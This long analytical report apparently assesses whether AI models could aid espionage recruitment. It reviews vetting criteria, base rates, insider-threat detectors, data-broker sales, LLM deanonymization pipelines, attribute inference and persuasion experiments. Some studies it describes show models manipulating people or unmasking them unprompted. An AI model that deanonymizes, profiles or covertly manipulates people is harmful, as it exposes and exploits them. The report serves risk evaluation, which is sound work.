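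Shaw and Sellers write that the science of judging security risk is in its infancy and that its ability to predict harmful acts is "not well established". They recommend using the critical path to decide which employees, among those who have already caused concern, to look at more closely. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, a PERSEREC report, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) assessed the part of the model that deals with predispositions by reviewing published research and interviewing nine experts on psychological assessment. They found solid evidence that traits such as narcissism and a tendency to anger are related to insider attacks, but much of the research consists of case studies or retrospective studies of people already caught. The report's preface calls the model descriptive rather than predictive.

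Baweja and colleagues concluded that it was too early to give every applicant to the Defense Department a psychological test. Testing is expensive, and people who want a job have good reason to hide their faults. All nine experts favoured testing more applicants than the department was testing, but not every applicant. Baweja and colleagues also suggested studying how traits relate to ordinary misconduct at work, which is common enough to measure. That might be the most practical way to find out whether the traits predict anything.

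An older essay, Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, helps explain why motives and stress predict betrayal so poorly. Heuer argues that betrayal requires an opportunity, a motive, a trigger and the ability to overcome one's inhibitions. Most people with access to secrets have the opportunity, and many have a motive. In Heuer's view, betrayal is rare because morality, loyalty and fear of being caught hold people back. Loyalty and conscience may be what separates a spy from a colleague with the same debts, but unlike debts and divorces, they mostly leave no records for an investigator or a model to find.

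Shaw and Sellers also suggest that intelligence officers could use a critical-path score to judge whether a foreign official is open to recruitment "or too great a risk". That risk matters for testing AI because an official with every sign of trouble might agree to spy and then drink, boast or break down. A model that always ranks the most troubled person first may therefore be choosing badly, even from the recruiter's point of view.

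### The base-rate problem

Suppose someone built a much better test than any of these. Its sensitivity, or recall, is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people who will betray their employer. Its specificity is 95%, meaning it clears 95% of everyone else. The government applies it to 1,000,000 people with clearances, 100 of whom will betray their employer.

The test flags 90 of the 100 offenders and 49,995 (5%) of the other 999,900 people. Only 90 of the 50,085 people it flags are offenders, so its precision is about 0.18%, or one in 556. The test is still informative, because a flagged person is about 18 times as likely as the average employee to be an offender, but the average employee's risk is only one in 10,000.

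Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because the precision would still be only 0.2%. For half of the flagged people to be offenders, the test could wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 999,900 others, which requires a specificity of about 99.99%.

Testing people repeatedly is more promising, but it works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. If they did, a second test of the same quality, given only to the 50,085 people who failed the first, would flag 81 offenders and about 2,500 others, for a precision of 3%. A third would leave 73 offenders and 125 others, for a precision of 37%, though the three tests together would miss 27 of the original 100 offenders. But the signs used in vetting are closely related. A loyal employee going through a bad divorce may fall into debt, drink more and get a poor review, and so fail three checks for the same reason.

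The National Research Council made a similar calculation for the polygraph. It imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a polygraph more accurate than any real one was likely to be. If the examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would fail too. If they set it high enough that only 39 loyal employees failed, they would catch two spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for screening staff, though it might still deter people or prompt confessions.

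The invented test above is more accurate than the National Research Council's imaginary polygraph, which wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees when it catches 80% of spies. But the test's precision is lower, at 0.18% compared with 0.5%, because the example assumes that one employee in 10,000 is a spy, while the council assumed one in 1,000. The council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per spy caught far more than a test's accuracy or threshold does. In one of its examples, about 81% of the people who fail a polygraph are guilty when half of those tested are guilty, but only about 0.4% are when one in 1,000 is. The council notes that this arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, so it would apply to a language model too.

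A recruiter's base rate probably differs from an employer's. The 100 offenders are the people who will betray their employer. An unknown number of others might do so if a skilled recruiter approached them, but no recruiter ever will. A model could therefore be better at finding recruitable people than these figures suggest, but records of past offenders can't show whether it is.

### Language models that look for insiders

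Some organisations already use software to look for insider threats in records of employees' computer activity. This is easier than vetting because the software looks for misuse that is already happening. Many of these detectors learn what ordinary activity looks like and flag unusual days for an analyst to review. Some recent ones use language models.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined detectors of this kind using CERT, a simulated set of workplace logs with scripted cases of misuse. Angdembay turned each worker's daily logs into text and trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on the logs of workers who had done nothing wrong. The detector scored a new day as more suspicious the less accurately the model predicted its text.

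The text included both what the worker did and a profile with details such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. When the score covered all of the text, a day of misuse scored higher than one of the same worker's normal days 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it covered only the worker's actions, the figure rose to 85%. Part of the original score had therefore reflected who the worker was. The profile still had some influence on the score for actions alone, because the trained model predicted identical actions less accurately when Angdembay attached another worker's profile to them.

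To explain to analysts why a model raised an alert, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on days of misuse. Angdembay tested whether such explanations are reliable. In one analysis, the five chosen features were active on only 14 of 73 days of misuse that had not been used to choose them, and all 14 belonged to two workers. Many of the chosen features changed when the insiders were compared with a different group of workers. In another test, removing five such features made the model worse at predicting what workers did, but no more so on days of misuse than on normal days. The features helped the model predict behaviour in general, so a security officer would be wrong to read them as signs of betrayal.

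Measuring the effect of removing features was also a problem. Researchers compare the removal with a control, a similar change to the model that leaves the features in place, and they have to decide what counts as similar. Angdembay calculated how far that definition would have to shift for the measured effect to disappear. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, it had to shift by at most 18% of the distance between two standard definitions. A shift of that size removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. An explanation that looks well supported may therefore depend on a technical choice that the analyst never hears about.

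The logs are simulated, which limits how far these findings apply to real workplaces. Someone scripted the misuse, so a detector may do well by learning the scriptwriter's idea of an insider. The simulated workers have personality scores but no marriages, creditors or handlers. A real recruit who passes on only the files she normally works with might never have a day of unusual activity. Angdembay does not claim that language models detect insiders better than other methods, or that organisations should use them.

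The finding about profiles suggests that a language model used to judge vulnerability might rate the same debt as more serious when the person has a foreign name or a junior job. Testers can check for this by giving the model two fictional files that are identical except for such details and comparing its answers.

### The guidelines as an answer key

Vetting criteria have not been shown to predict betrayal, but they might still help testers score a model's judgments. The main objection is that they were written for adjudicators, who decide whether the government should accept the risk of trusting someone and must resolve doubts against that person. This policy can be sensible even if hardly any of the people refused would have spied. According to the guidelines, there is "no positive test for allegiance". A recruiter wants to know whether a particular person would do a specific thing for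 a specific client, which is a narrower question.

Marta, the invented engineer, shows how far the two judgments can differ. Suppose she applied for a clearance and her file contained the four facts below.

| Fact about Marta | Under the guidelines | For a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| A debt, repaid years ago | A financial concern, now mitigated | Of little use |
| Anger about a cancelled project | No guideline is devoted to it | A possible opening |
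| An old drink-driving conviction | An alcohol concern, weaker with time | A poor threat, because it is on public record |
| A brother in a country that spies on the United States | A foreign-influence concern | Useful mainly to that country's government |

The adjudicator and the recruiter agree about the debt, largely because the mitigating conditions take account of time and repayment. They disagree most about Marta's anger. Disgruntlement and the wish for recognition or to please someone all appear often among the recent spies in Herbig's data, but none of the thirteen guidelines is devoted to them. A tester who used the guidelines alone would give a model no credit for noticing Marta's grievance, even though it is the most promising fact in the file for a recruiter.

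The guidelines do give raters a shared, public standard. Without one, each expert would judge vulnerability by personal experience, and a model's score would depend on which experts the testers hired. RAND, a US research organisation, urges applicants for sensitive jobs to read the guidelines in full. Trained adjudicators already know how to apply them. Other researchers could check a score based on the guidelines or repeat the test with new files.

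Raters can disagree even when they share a standard, especially one that ends in a common-sense judgment. Testers should have several adjudicators rate the same fictional files separately, and correct their rate of agreement for chance. Suppose that two adjudicators each call 80% of the facts harmless and agree on 84% of them. They would agree on 68% by chance alone, so their agreement is 16 points better than chance out of a possible 32, which statisticians call a kappa of 0.5. Marking a model wrong on facts that the adjudicators disagree about would make little sense.

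Even perfect agreement would show only that the model judges files as adjudicators do. That is still useful to know, because a recruiter also needs to tell current concerns from outdated ones. Testers could cover the rest of the recruiter's judgment by adding categories for grievance, recognition and the wish to please, and having people with experience of recruiting sources rate those separately. They should also write the fictional files in everyday language. The guidelines have been public for years, so a model has probably seen them in training and could match a phrase such as "good-faith effort to repay" to the right mitigating condition without understanding anything about the person.

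## What can models learn about a person from open and breached data?

The file on Marta contained four true facts, each correctly matched to her. Assembling such a file can involve identification, which means working out whom a piece of writing or a record belongs to, and attribute inference, which means working out facts the person never stated. Researchers have tested models on both. Whether models can also recognise which facts would give a recruiter leverage is a separate question.

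How much a recruiter has to identify and infer depends on the data. Records stolen from a personnel office already name the people in them, but a recruiter using pseudonymous posts has to work out who wrote them.

### What a recruiter could steal or buy

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most of the government's background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen investigation records on 21.5 million people. Most were current, former or would-be federal employees and contractors. Applicants for a clearance fill in a questionnaire about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and psychological treatment, so for many people the hackers obtained much of what an official would read when deciding whether to grant a clearance. A model would have little left to identify or infer from such a file, but it could read millions of them and pick out a few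 for a human to review.

Stolen files go out of date, however. A file from 2015 may list a debt that the person repaid in 2017, and it will omit her divorce in 2021, but her parents' birthplaces will still be correct. A recruiter would need newer data to tell which old facts still matter.

Newer personnel records have also leaked. According to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026), the stolen data included Social Security numbers and job details. Whittaker (2026), in *What can we learn from the data breaches of FBI and Pentagon*, writes that the intruders went unnoticed for nine months, and that the government discovered a separate breach of FBI personnel records within weeks of this one. A Social Security number helps a thief confirm that two files describe the same person, though it gives the thief no leverage over that person.

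Data brokers, companies that collect, infer and sell information about people, sell much of the rest. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) spent a year at Duke University studying how easily a foreign government could buy data on American soldiers. The team searched 533 brokers' websites, contacted 12 brokers and bought data from three, paying 12 to 32 cents per person.

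One file covered 4,951 active-duty personnel in and around Washington and gave their names, home addresses, incomes, credit ratings, religions and marital status, among other things. Another listed 15,000 military personnel, with checkboxes for 15 ailments and health conditions. A third included people's interest in gambling. All three brokers also sold files to the team when it used a .asia web domain and a Singaporean internet address. One broker let the team select people near particular military bases.

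Some brokers checked their customers. Two refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company. Another said it would have to verify the team's identity if the team paid by credit card, but not if it paid by wire, so the team paid by wire.

Sherman told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that these purchases were "kind of the floor" of what a foreign government could do, since its spies could also set up shell companies or hack the brokers. He said someone could "theoretically" use the data for blackmail, but the team did not try to use it on anyone. Brokers infer some of what they sell, so an entry for gambling may be a guess based on other habits.

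Adversaries appear to use commercial data against soldiers. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) describes reports to military officials that someone had used commercially available location data to target US forces in war zones. Those reports do not concern recruitment.

### What US rules now forbid

The Duke team called the trade "highly unregulated". Since then the US government has restricted sales to some foreign buyers. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes a programme that works like an export control. It took effect on 8 April 2025, with further audit and reporting duties from 5 October. DLA Piper's *DOJ Data Security Program compliance* (2025) explains that companies may not sell the data it covers to countries of concern or to people and firms tied to them. Companies must also meet security requirements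 to give employees, vendors or investors there access to such data. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists the six countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

The programme covers data related to the US government and bulk data on Americans' health, finances, location, genes and bodies. Its thresholds for bulk data vary by type of data. SecurityWeek reports that one of the government's stated fears is that these countries will use bulk data to develop AI that targets particular people for blackmail, espionage and coercion.

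The rule would not stop a broker from selling the same files to an American fraudster. It also depends on brokers knowing their customers, and a broker that skips identity checks for anyone who pays by wire may not notice that a customer is fronting for one of the six governments. Enforcement is uncertain too. Cleary Gottlieb's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* points out that the Justice Department's National Security Division did not mention the programme when it set out its priorities in 2026. The law firm asks whether the department is pursuing criminal violations at all. Repeating the Duke purchases would be a cheap way to find out how much has changed.

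### Finding the person behind the text

People may be more open when they write under a pseudonym, so their posts could reveal a grievance or an affair that a recruiter is looking for. The recruiter can make little use of the posts until he knows who wrote them.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself, could identify a person from a description based on that person's writing. For the forum users, they first removed names and other direct identifiers. Running the agent cost $1 to $4 per person.

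| People | Correctly identified | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 226 of 338 (67%) | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 13 of 25 (52%) | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 9 of 36 (25%) | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed about AI | 9 of 33 (27%) | 82%, as judged by hand |

The career group was probably harder because many of its members discussed ordinary programming topics and never mentioned an employer or a distinctive project.

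The scientists came from a set of interviews that Anthropic, an AI developer, had published after removing some identifying details. The true names are not public, so Lermen and colleagues compared each proposed match with the transcript and rejected two of the 11. They had chosen only the 33 scientists, out of 125, who talked about their past research, which often appears in published papers. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, most with people in other kinds of work, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. This lower figure is a better guide to ordinary employees, though it may be too low because it excludes correct matches that nobody could verify.

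It is hard to tell how much of an agent's success is due to the search engine, so Lermen and colleagues built another system with four separate stages. They gave it a problem closer to a recruiter's, which was to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

In the extraction stage, a model reads an account's posts and summarises them in a short biography. In the search stage, software converts each biography into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that biographies with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the 100 accounts most similar to the LinkedIn profile. In the reasoning stage, one model chooses the most likely match of the 100 or declines to choose, and a more capable model checks the choice. In the calibration stage, the system uses the second model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer. When the required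 confidence is higher, the system names fewer people, but a larger share of its answers are correct.

Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage. When Lermen and colleagues required 99% precision, an older statistical method that compares lists of employers, schools and skills found 0.1% of the accounts. Extraction and search found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. The system's recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000.

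People who have written more are much easier to match. In another test, the system had to match users across Reddit's film forums using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### How researchers knew the right names

Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identity they could check without unmasking anyone who was hiding. Some Hacker News users link to their own LinkedIn page, so the team removed the links and other direct identifiers and tested whether the system could reconnect the two accounts. On Reddit, the team split single accounts in two, by forum or by date, and treated the halves as different people's accounts. When splitting by date, it discarded a year of comments from the middle so that the halves would not cover the same events. The system matched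 about a third of these users at 99% precision.

Both methods probably overstate recall for people who try to hide. Somebody who links to their CV has little reason to avoid mentioning their city or employer elsewhere. The two halves of a split account share interests and habits, but a person with a secret account may use it for quite different subjects. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their precision figures should carry over better, because they wouldn't expect a well-calibrated system to make more wrong guesses about an average user.

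But precision falls when the base rate is low, as it does in vetting. Everyone in the LinkedIn test had an account to find, while many employees at a real firm have never posted under a pseudonym. Suppose a system finds the right account for 50% of employees who have one, picks a wrong account for another 1% of that group, and picks an account for 2% of employees who have none. If all 10,000 employees at a firm have an account, 98% of the system's picks are right. If only 100 do, it picks 50 right accounts and 199 wrong ones, so its precision is 20%.

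Lermen and colleagues derive a formula for this effect and apply it to a simpler version of their system, using 5,000 Reddit users who had a match and 5,000 who had none. They estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

That estimate is less certain than it looks. To reach 90% precision at such a low base rate, the system could wrongly name an account for only about one in a million of the users without a match, and a test with 5,000 such users can't measure an error rate that low. The system must have made no errors among them at the chosen threshold, but a true error rate as high as six in 10,000 could also produce that result, and nearly all of the system's answers would then be wrong.

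To test models against known answers, Wen and Li found 822 people who had disclosed their identity in public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. A model used facts from those pages to write a fictional interview with each person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Wen and Li then asked 15 model setups to identify the interviewees. The best five each got 47% to 48% right.

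Two of those five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Three open-weight models also identified between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web, relying on what they had learned in training. These rates would probably be lower for ordinary employees, because Wen and Li built every interview from facts already online.

The models' confidence ratings were often a good guide to whether a name was correct, which would help a recruiter avoid approaching the wrong person. For the six strongest setups, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence.

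Wen and Li also tested ways of protecting people. They used software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one setup had solved. At least one setup still solved 85% of them. Testers therefore can't rely on deleting names to protect real people whose writing they use, and would do better to invent people.

When Wen and Li instead told the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on these interviews fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. A tester who reads only the final answers would miss this, so testers need to record the searches too.

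A model may also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents an anonymous record and a second source that contained matching clues. When the user requested only a harmless analysis, Claude 4.5 still linked the record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A developer who blocks only explicit requests to unmask people would not prevent these identifications.

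Ko and colleagues also studied search histories, which are closer to what a thief might obtain. AOL, an internet company, released its users' searches without their names in 2006. The researchers picked 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and left out any that openly identified their owner. An agent with web access named 10 owners whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The share would probably be smaller in a random sample of AOL users. Naming the owner of a search history also links that person to any searches about illness, lawsuits, debts or a family crisis.

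### Inferring what people haven't stated

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a commuter who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

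GPT-4 was the best of the nine models, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It was right about sex in 98% of cases and location in 86%, but about income in only 62.5%, a figure based on just 40 people. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models worked 240 times as fast as human readers, at a hundredth of the cost. Lermen and colleagues cite similar results from a 2025 system by Du and colleagues, which extracted attributes with 85% to 92% accuracy, though on a different test.

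An answer counted as "right" if it matched what the researchers had inferred from reading the same profile. They scored only the answers they were fairly sure of. GPT-4 therefore did almost as well as a careful reader on facts that a careful reader can find. It got no credit for anything the researchers missed, and if both they and the model took a joke about being rich literally, the model's answer would count as correct.

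A chatbot can also draw facts out in conversation. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly trying to learn a user's age, sex and location. It guessed correctly 59% of the time over 224 conversations. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts, so it is unclear how well this would work on a real person.

None of the eight attributes is a vulnerability in itself. Income is the closest, but people on high incomes also get into debt, and a recruiter would learn more from the credit ratings that brokers sell. Models often don't need to infer health problems, because people write openly about their illnesses in forums for others who have them, but identifying the author is difficult. Text is more useful for learning how someone feels about a problem, since a credit rating doesn't show whether a person is ashamed of their debt or has stopped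 worrying about it.

Personality might help a recruiter decide how to approach someone. Psychologists commonly describe it using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which GPT models estimated these traits from people's writing. The estimates had correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 with people's own questionnaire scores. At a correlation of 0.33, a model asked which of two people is more neurotic would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

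Newer models may do better. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wright and colleagues in which models' personality ratings were comparable to or better than those from people who knew the person. If that holds for writing that a stranger could obtain, such ratings would give a recruiter a real advantage. But Kuo could not have learned from a neuroticism or extraversion score that Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst he recruited, hoped for a consulting job.

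### Which facts would move someone?

Lermen, Wen, Ko and their colleagues measure how well a model can identify a person by name, Staab and colleagues measure how well it can infer facts about them, and the personality studies measure how well it can infer their traits. None of these studies tests whether a model can recognise what could be used as leverage over that person.

*CogManip* (2026) comes closer. In this benchmark's 1,000 scenarios, 13 models converse with simulated users designed to have particular psychological vulnerabilities. It measures how far the models use 15 manipulation strategies, but a model can manipulate someone without understanding what troubles them, for example by inventing a deadline it could use on anyone. To measure whether a model recognises leverage, researchers would need to record which vulnerability it chose and compare that with the one the designers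 had planted. The designers also warn that simulated users may lack real people's irrationality and ways of resisting.

Phishing experiments have a similar gap. Researchers have used models to profile people and write tailored emails, but a click doesn't show which fact in the email prompted it, or whether a generic email would have worked as well.

Recognising leverage is harder to score than finding facts because it involves predicting what a person would do if someone tried to recruit them, which a tester can't look up the way they can look up a debt. Suppose two of Marta's colleagues each owe $30,000. One has told his wife and is paying it off with a second job. The other has hidden his debt from his wife and is borrowing more to pay the interest. A data broker might list the same credit rating for both. The second man looks easier to recruit, but he may be so afraid of losing his job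 that he reports the first stranger who offers him money.

The available data also cover some motives much better than others. Brokers' files and inferred attributes cover financial motives fairly well, and a birthplace or a relative abroad may hint at divided loyalties. But the data contain little about resentment at work or the wish to please a friend or gain recognition, all common motives among recent American spies.

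If testers invent people and decide what would move them, a model may only be guessing what the writer had in mind, as with the scripted logs used to test insider-threat detectors. Consenting volunteers could provide a better answer by saying which of their own concerns would most influence them. The studies of personality already collect writing and self-reports from the same people. For example, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) uses interviews with 555 people about recent emotional and social experiences, along with a questionnaire they filled in at the time.

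Even that would only be their own opinion of themselves. A stronger test would make two harmless requests of similar volunteers and compare the responses. One request would use the fact the model chose, and the other an equally true fact it rejected. If people agreed to both equally often, the model would have found facts about them but gained no leverage from doing so.

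## Can models persuade people to act against their own interests?

The closest published experiments measure whether talking with a model changes what people think or do, and in some of them the model also has a few facts about the person. The participants are paid volunteers, and most of what they agree to does them no harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about recruitment. But the researchers randomly assigned people to groups and counted the refusals, which nobody can do with espionage records.

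### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, on 10,101 people. They ran separate experiments on public policy, personal finance and health in each of three countries, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum (1,000 dollars or pounds, or 100,000 rupees) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but with worse side effects.

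About a third of the participants then exchanged at least five messages with a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues (explicit steering). Another third talked to a model given only the goal (non-explicit steering). The rest read flip cards that mostly favored one side. Because the cards were slanted too, the experiments measure how much more a chatbot influences people than one-sided written material does.

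If the model or the cards argued against a participant's first opinion, the researchers checked whether the opinion crossed 50. If the arguments supported it, they checked whether the participant moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Each experiment also offered participants two actions, one free and one that cost money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra $1, £1 or ₹60 on their chosen strategy. In health, they could ask for a consultation and give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

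| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: opinion flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: preference flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
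| Finance: staked the extra money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: preference flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for a consultation | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model did best in finance, where it flipped nearly twice as many preferences as the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the funds better after discussing them, in which case some of the effect came from ordinary explanation. Finance was also the only subject in which the model got significantly more people to commit money. But staking the money was not a bad decision, because the stake could double, stay the same or fall by half, and would grow by 17% on average if those outcomes were equally likely.

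In one health comparison, the model did worse than the cards. Under non-explicit steering it strengthened 50% of preferences, against 58% for the cards (an odds ratio of 0.73). The cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The result barely reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that talking to a model puts people off. Still, a tester who had studied only health would have reached a much more reassuring verdict on Gemini 3 Pro than one who had studied only finance.

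In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay than British and American participants, even though their opinions strengthened less often. Because these comparisons include the people who read cards, they don't show whether the model was more effective in India.

### Counting manipulative cues

In the policy experiments, explicit steering made the model use more manipulative cues, but it did not persuade significantly more people. In finance and health, explicit steering beat non-explicit steering on three of the four measures of belief but on none of the measures of behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether cues produced the extra changes of belief in finance and health.

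People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue of this kind was significantly associated with what people did. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The counts are approximate. The language model that identified the cues was right about 95% of clear examples, but on harder cases it matched human raters only 57% of the time. Experts' labels agreed with the model's only slightly more often than chance would predict, and they agreed with lay raters' labels no more often than chance.

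Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which a second model played the participant, with a set level of expertise and resistance. Cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering, and 1.9% when the model's only task was to help the simulated person decide. With real people, the first two rates were 30.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the difference probably arose because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. Simulated conversations may still be useful for comparing two versions of a model, since the conditions ranked in the same order. But a tester who reported 64.5% as the rate for real users would overstate it by about a factor of two.

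### Are models more persuasive than people?

A set of cards is a weak comparison. A recruiter deciding whether to use a model would want to know how it compares with a human, and two groups of researchers have tested this with money at stake.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid volunteers for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. A chat partner tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding. The experiment involved 1,242 people. The quiz takers knew that the partner's advice might be unhelpful.

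People chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. Some would have chosen it anyway, but people given Claude's misleading advice also scored lower than people who took the quiz alone. Of these trials, this one comes closest to getting people to act against their own interests, since wrong answers cost them money, but they didn't know they were doing so. Unlike the human persuaders' influence, Claude's faded over the ten questions, apparently because people learned that it had misled them.

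Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

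In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the models' advantage seems to come from speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could rarely tell them apart.

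A recruiter's model would often have to pose as a human, like Marta's supposed market researcher. Sending her 294 words in under a second would reveal that it was an AI. At a human pace, it might lose its advantage over the best human persuaders, but it would still match them at a much lower cost and could talk to many people at once.

### Does knowing the person help?

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a message becomes when it uses facts about the recipient. If the effect is large, a model that can profile people is more dangerous than one that can't.

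The case that models can persuade people to act against their own interests rests largely on *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model write adverts and political appeals to suit a single trait or moral value, and tested them on 1,788 people. Extraverts, for example, preferred an iPhone advert written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were statistically significant. In the last study, people who first saw an advert for a weekend in Rome that suited their own most distinctive trait said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The same comparison for a pair of trainers showed no significant difference.

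*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), however, found that personalisation made little difference in conversations between 76,977 people in the UK and 19 models. The study tested three methods. In the first, researchers told the model what the person thought about the issue and why. In the second, they trained models on past conversations along with the participants' opinions and personal details. In the third, a separate model used such data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive.

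*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to support Matz. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on subjects such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a human without it.

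That figure combines the effect of replacing a human debater with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the information. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by about 22%, which was not significant. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives about 1.48, so the information itself raised the odds by roughly 48%. This is a large effect, but only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the difference between the two versions was barely significant (p = 0.04). Human debaters who received the same information did no better than those who didn't.

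### Do different definitions explain the conflict?

The studies define personalisation differently, and this accounts for part of the disagreement.

Matz mostly compares adverts that suit the reader with adverts written for the opposite kind of person. Suppose readers rate a generic advert 5 out of 7, a well-matched one 5.2 and a badly matched one 4.6. Matching then appears to add 0.6 points, but switching from the generic advert to the well-matched one would add only 0.2. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies can't separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) did separate them, in two studies of charity appeals. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one. A recruiter with a wrong or outdated profile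 might therefore do better with a generic appeal.

The studies measure different outcomes too. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found a benefit from matching adverts to personality, but it asked people how persuasive the adverts were, and people can rate an advert highly without acting on it. When Matz and colleagues showed each of 320 people only one version of an advert, people rated the matching version as more effective but were not significantly more willing to pay.

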